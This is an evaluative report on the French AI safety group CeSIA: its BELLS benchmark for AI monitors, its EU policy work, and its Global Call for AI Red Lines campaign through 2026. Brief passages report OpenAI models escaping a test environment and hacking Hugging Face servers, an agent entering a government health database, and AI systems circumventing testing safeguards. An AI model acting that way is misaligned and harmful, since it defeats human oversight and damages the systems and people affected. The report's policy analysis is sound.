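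A regulator could use a test like BELLS if a company argues that its model is safe because a monitor watches it. CeSIA noted that there was no widely recognised way to check whether such monitors work. The OECD's profile of Alexandre Variengien, CeSIA's first head of research, describes BELLS as a bridge between technical research and governance. CeSIA presented BELLS at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and Segerie and two colleagues published a further paper on misuse detection in 2025. The OECD also included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The listing only makes the tool easier to find, and CeSIA has not named a regulator that uses it.

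CeSIA most wanted to reach the future French AI safety institute. In its announcement, CeSIA wrote that it was advising the government on creating the institute and had close links with LNE, which it expected to set it up. France announced the institute, INESIA, around the time of the summit. The security page of ActuIA, a French AI news site, dates the announcement to February 2025. ActuIA also reports that LNE was not the sole founder, since ANSSI took part in creating INESIA, and describes the institute's purpose as coordination. INESIA links existing public bodies, including LNE, and is not a new laboratory.

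CeSIA can't take much credit for INESIA's existence. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, when CeSIA was only a few weeks or months old, ten countries and the EU pledged to create such institutes. Torchio counts France among those that followed through. CeSIA's advice could have affected how INESIA works or what it tests, but CeSIA has not said what it advised, so its advice can't be compared with the result.

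### The Code of Practice

In Brussels, CeSIA worked on the AI Act's Code of Practice. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code explains how they can do so. Hundreds of organisations and experts commented on successive drafts. Segerie writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds and that its recommendations were "included verbatim in the final draft".

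If true, this would be CeSIA's clearest policy success, because companies use the code to show that they comply with the law. CeSIA could easily prove it by printing a sentence from a submission next to the same sentence in the code, but it does not appear to have done so. Segerie also doesn't say which recommendations he means or how many there were, so for now his word is the only evidence. Even an exact match would leave some doubt about who deserves credit, since several groups may have asked for the same wording.

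Whatever CeSIA added to the code, it did not secure mandatory outside testing of AI models, which it evidently considers essential. In its July 2026 newsletter, it complained that AI developers "grade their own homework", because no independent body has to evaluate their models and they choose their own thresholds for acceptable risk. The European Commission had also moved in the opposite direction in late 2025, when it announced a substantial loosening of the AI rules in the name of simplification. CeSIA criticised the change for letting AI providers judge their own case.

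### From adviser to evaluator

CeSIA has since gained a more official role. Segerie lists a position from 2026 to 2028 as an evaluator for the EU AI Office on "harmful manipulation", one of the risks the code covers. CeSIA shares the contract with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, three organisations that study or test AI systems. CeSIA focuses on risk modelling, working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

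A paid contract is better evidence of standing than an invitation or a citation, because the AI Office presumably had other bidders. If the Office uses the work to decide whether a company has complied, the contract could also have more effect than anything CeSIA did around the summit. Segerie's CV is again the only source for these details, and he gives neither the value of the contract nor CeSIA's share.

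The contract also puts CeSIA in a slightly awkward position. On 9 July 2026, it sent an open letter to the president of the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, asking the Commission to enforce the AI Act diligently. Six other European organisations joined it, along with Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, who had co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act. CeSIA was lobbying its own client for a policy that would probably create more work for evaluators. It held its views on enforcement before it had the contract, so there is no reason to think that money changed them, but readers of the letter should know about the contract.

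The timing was good because on 2 August the Commission was due to gain the power to demand documents from AI providers, have their models evaluated, order corrections and fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. In the newsletter, CeSIA made its case by comparing AI with aviation. The EU's 1,389-page standard for large aeroplanes requires any failure that could destroy the aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the regulator's own pilots take part in the test flights.

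The comparison supports independent testing better than it supports CeSIA's other claims. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but nobody has a comparable method for a language model, so a similar numerical limit would be hard to apply. CeSIA also blamed the lack of independent evaluation for daily AI incidents. Its main example was two OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and hacked the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Because this happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations, a certificate required before sale, like the one for aeroplanes, would have come too late to prevent it. Rules on how companies run their own tests would have been more relevant.

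## How far has its campaign for AI red lines got?

The Paris summit ended without a new commitment on catastrophic risks, and CeSIA took the matter to the UN. On 22 September 2025 it launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter urging governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". CeSIA started the project and ran it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and The Future Society, which had gathered experts' views for the summit.

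In the letter, the organisers warn of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and loss of human control, but don't name any red lines. The FAQ on the campaign's website gives examples, though the organisers don't endorse any of them. The examples include bans on certain uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, and on certain behaviour by AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission.

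In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, Segerie and Russell explained how such rules could work. Experts would agree on some behaviour that is clearly acceptable and some that clearly isn't, then use test cases to narrow the grey area between them. This is fairly easy for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions. It is harder for "power-seeking", since a system may acquire more computing power only to finish a user's task. Once the line is clear, developers would have to prove before release that their system won't cross it, as nuclear operators do for a new plant.

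The article concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" couldn't prove this. Applied strictly, a red line on AI behaviour could therefore keep most of today's leading models off the market. The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". That is plausible for a ban on AI-launched nuclear weapons, which the US and China have already accepted in principle, but much less so for a rule that would stop both countries' biggest AI companies from selling their products.

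### Who signed

More than 200 people signed before the launch, including 10 Nobel laureates. Segerie counted 11 laureates later that week, and CeSIA counted 12 by December. The website now reports more than 300 prominent signatories and more than 90 organisations.

Two of the headline numbers are a little inflated. Nine of the 12 Nobel laureates won the prize themselves. The other three are Ahmet Üzümcü, who received it on behalf of the chemical weapons watchdog OPCW, and two scientists who held posts at the UN's climate panel when it won. CeSIA and Segerie also claim "10 former heads of state", but the signatories named on the website include only three former presidents and one former prime minister. Segerie's wording in September 2025, "former heads of state and ministers", was accurate, but the later version omits "and ministers".

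The list of signatories is impressive. It includes OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security and several leading Chinese researchers, so the campaign reached people on both sides of the race it wants to restrain. They signed as individuals, though. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as a company, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

*AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, an independent account of the week in Communications of the ACM, also confirms the UN launch, reporting that the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa devoted her opening address to red lines. Yoshua Bengio then mentioned the call in a speech to the Security Council. CeSIA says the call was "presented" there, but the passage it quotes is one sentence long.

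After that meeting, Segerie wrote that almost all Council members favoured AI regulation or red lines. The remarks he quoted from China and France were about lethal autonomous weapons, which diplomats had been discussing for years, and showed little about either country's views on limits for advanced models. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Segerie pointed out that the US was not against every international norm, since President Trump had just offered to build an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. But offering to use AI to enforce an existing treaty is very different from accepting a new treaty on AI.

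CeSIA also reports 300 media mentions, including in the New York Times, the BBC and Le Monde. The news agencies AP and AFP both covered the call, so many of the 300 may be reprints of the same two stories. The coverage was still wide for an organisation with seven or eight staff.

### The misjudged timetable

Segerie made CeSIA's clearest admission of error in a comment under the announcement on LessWrong. Some of his team had thought they could finish the project in ten days after the Paris summit. He wrote that he had been more realistic, "but even I was off by an order of magnitude".

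The summit closed on 11 February and the call came out on 22 September, 223 days later. That was about 22 times as long as the optimists had estimated. Segerie's own estimate, if he meant the phrase literally, was about three weeks.

"We learned our lesson," he added. But getting governments to negotiate is far harder than collecting signatures for a letter, and within three months CeSIA was planning for a UN resolution the following September.

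### The objections

The sharpest criticism came from LessWrong, where most readers share CeSIA's worries. One reader was disappointed that the letter didn't mention extinction. Segerie replied that the team had left it out deliberately, because the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Policymakers found "losing meaningful human control" more concrete, and that loss would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. This is a good answer, because a treaty that prevented loss of control would be just as useful without the word "extinction".

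Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the more serious complaint that the letter would mean about as much if it called for "good AI governance" instead of red lines. He invented three bad red lines: bans on AI that threatens many jobs, that makes inaccurate statements, or that takes water from communities short of it. He argued that nothing in the campaign's definition distinguished these from the organisers' own examples. He also expected conflict once signatories discovered that they had agreed to different things. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* similarly complained that the campaign had left governments "kinda the hard part".

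Segerie answered that naming a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would have done harm. He also argued that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, and having a number matters more than which number it is. For AI, he suggested starting from thresholds that companies had already written, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model that can fully automate AI research until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

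He is right about arbitrary thresholds, but that is a reason to set one, and the letter didn't. His remark about the core team is also worrying, because if a few like-minded people couldn't settle the wording, 193 governments will find it much harder.

Another reader objected that the campaign had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, even though the convention had no verification and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Segerie said that this was why the letter asked for verification, and that he would see about adding a caveat. The website still cites the convention without a caveat, but it now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors and is a much better precedent.

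Segerie also told Habryka that 300 articles reporting that Nobel laureates wanted global AI regulation were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". This is a modest standard, since the letter calls for an enforceable agreement within 15 months.

### The plan for 2026

CeSIA set itself a higher standard in its December 2025 proposal on Manifund, which asked for at least $150,000 for the first half of 2026 and about $400,000 for the full year. The money would pay for two project leads, trips to the UN in New York and Geneva, events in Singapore and Delhi, and advice from professional UN lobbyists. The appeal does not appear to have reached its minimum, but CeSIA went ahead with much of the programme anyway, perhaps with help from the grant Longview had recommended.

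The plan had two tracks. On the technical track, CeSIA would bring AI companies' safety teams together to agree on common risk thresholds. Their current thresholds differ. For AI that speeds up AI research, for example, CeSIA noted that OpenAI's threshold was a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's a twofold one, while some companies had none. A cautious company therefore has to stop earlier than its competitors. CeSIA hoped to write the common thresholds into official guidance, including the part of the EU's Code of Practice that makes companies say which systemic risks they will accept.

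On the diplomatic track, CeSIA would find a "champion state" to promote red lines, ideally France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. If no champion appeared, CeSIA would concentrate on the companies. If the companies refused, it would ask regulators and AI safety institutes to set thresholds for them. If relations between the great powers got in the way, it would work with a coalition of willing countries.

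CeSIA also listed seven levels of success, which makes this the easiest of its plans to check. The last column of the table below shows the status of each level in early December 2026.

| Level | What CeSIA would count as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding | It learns from the work and shares what it did | Reached, though it could hardly fail |
| 2. Awareness | Senior policymakers know more about AI risks | Reached, for many reasons |
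| 3. Policy norm | Countries or companies accept that risk thresholds need international coordination | Mostly reached in November |
| 4. Technical readiness | Better-defined thresholds are ready for use | Partly reached |
| 5. Lab harmonisation | Safety-conscious companies adopt common thresholds | Not reached |
| 6. Political agreement | A G7 statement or UN resolution mentions red lines | No sign of one |
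| 7. Hard resolution | A UN resolution opens negotiations by the end of 2026 | Not reached |

### From Delhi to Evian

The organisers had hoped governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February, but the governments endorsed none. CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" 15 times in their declaration and partly blamed the US, which had again rejected global governance. It took some comfort from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all spoken in favour of international oversight within a few days. Dario Amodei of Anthropic even thought a global treaty with verification, signed by China, was possible.

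CeSIA's own workshop in Delhi drew officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO, according to Segerie. CeSIA had planned to use a second workshop that month, at UNESCO in Paris, to seek a consensus among civil society groups on risk thresholds. Segerie reports that the participants instead reached a consensus on "political bottlenecks".

The campaign says it held six workshops in five countries in six months and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries. It also says that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But all six were already in the letter or the examples published with it, which participants had probably read. Agreeing on areas of risk is also much easier than agreeing on what to prohibit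 within each one.

The technical track moved slowly. At a pilot workshop CeSIA held in October 2024, company staff and heads of organisations agreed that common thresholds were needed. At the London workshop in March 2026, the companies discussed harmonising their thresholds, but no common threshold seems to have followed.

CeSIA wanted a statement from the G7 summit in June committing governments to build the capacity for a coordinated slowdown of AI development if a system crossed a red line or showed some other extreme warning sign. The request was clever because it asked governments to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. France had said it wanted to work towards a global consensus on AI safety. The G7 held a meeting on AI at Evian, but there is no sign that the G7 made the commitment.

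### The UN Dialogue and the model treaty

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July. CeSIA had planned to organise a public consultation on red lines or get them onto the agenda. The campaign had hoped for an outcome document listing clear and verifiable red lines, but no such document seems to have appeared.

CeSIA analyzed all 1,534 submissions that governments, companies, universities and civil society groups had sent to the Dialogue. It found that 73% cited safety and nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure. Binding rules were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies.

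CeSIA favours binding rules and classified the submissions itself, so the findings need some caution. Mentioning safety also takes little commitment, and organisations that write to the UN about AI governance are more likely than most to want it. But CeSIA published every submission along with the quotations behind its figures, so anyone can check the work. It has rarely made its own results so easy to verify. Its summary omits the share of submissions that supported red lines, which is the figure that matters most to the campaign.

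The same month, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model treaty on advanced AI. More than 25 specialists in international governance worked on it. CeSIA contributed to the section on red lines, which covers autonomous cyberweapons, help with weapons of mass destruction and circumventing human control.

The treaty partly answers Habryka, since it contains actual prohibitions and mechanisms to enforce them. It is also the best evidence for level 4. But a negotiator would still need to know how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and how to test whether a model gives that much.

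### A warmer autumn

Political support for controls on AI grew in the autumn. On 7 September, Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wanted common safety limits and independent verification. Two weeks later, a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. France, the country CeSIA most wanted to champion red lines, was not among the first to sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, though it appears to have joined within days.

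France did more at the Security Council, where it used its presidency on 23 September to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Assembly debate raised AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The US and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents. But Kratsios again warned the Council about a drift "toward global governance", and the General Assembly does not appear to have adopted the resolution on red lines that CeSIA had planned for that month.

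The campaign came closest to a breakthrough on 9 November, when six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed a declaration in Paris at an event hosted by President Macron. They promised in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". That comes close to CeSIA's third level, for which it had suggested getting companies to sign a shared statement.

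*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's complaint that the declaration was too weak, and noted that the declaration set no shared risk limits. The US, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

Those absences weaken the fallback plan of a coalition of the willing. The campaign cites the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which smaller countries agreed to without the largest military powers. But a country that gives up landmines makes its own territory safer whatever others do, while a dangerous model built in California or Shanghai can cause harm anywhere. A coalition could still ban such a model from its markets, though it would have less power over what companies do with models they haven't released.

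CeSIA had predicted that cautious companies would accept limits if their competitors had to accept them too. Evidence for this is growing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. But with less than four weeks of 2026 left, the enforceable agreement that the letter demanded will almost certainly miss its deadline.

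### How much was CeSIA's doing?

CeSIA wrote in its proposal that reaching level 3 or 4 would already have substantial value. By that standard the year was a partial success, and the evidence for level 3 comes from governments and the press rather than CeSIA. But the levels describe the state of the world, which could have improved without CeSIA's help.

AI systems probably did more than the campaign to change governments' minds. The Hugging Face hack happened in July, and on the day of the Security Council meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. The leaders' call in September cited AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards. The Paris declaration names several earlier efforts that led to it, including the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and the leaders' call, but not the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

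CeSIA says it has briefed senior French policymakers, so it may still have influenced France, but it hasn't pointed to a decision that its advice changed. Its best argument for counterfactual impact is in the December proposal, where it wrote that other organisations active at the UN had told it they wouldn't work on red lines. If so, few others would have run this campaign. Those organisations may also have known the UN well enough to doubt it would pass a resolution within a year.
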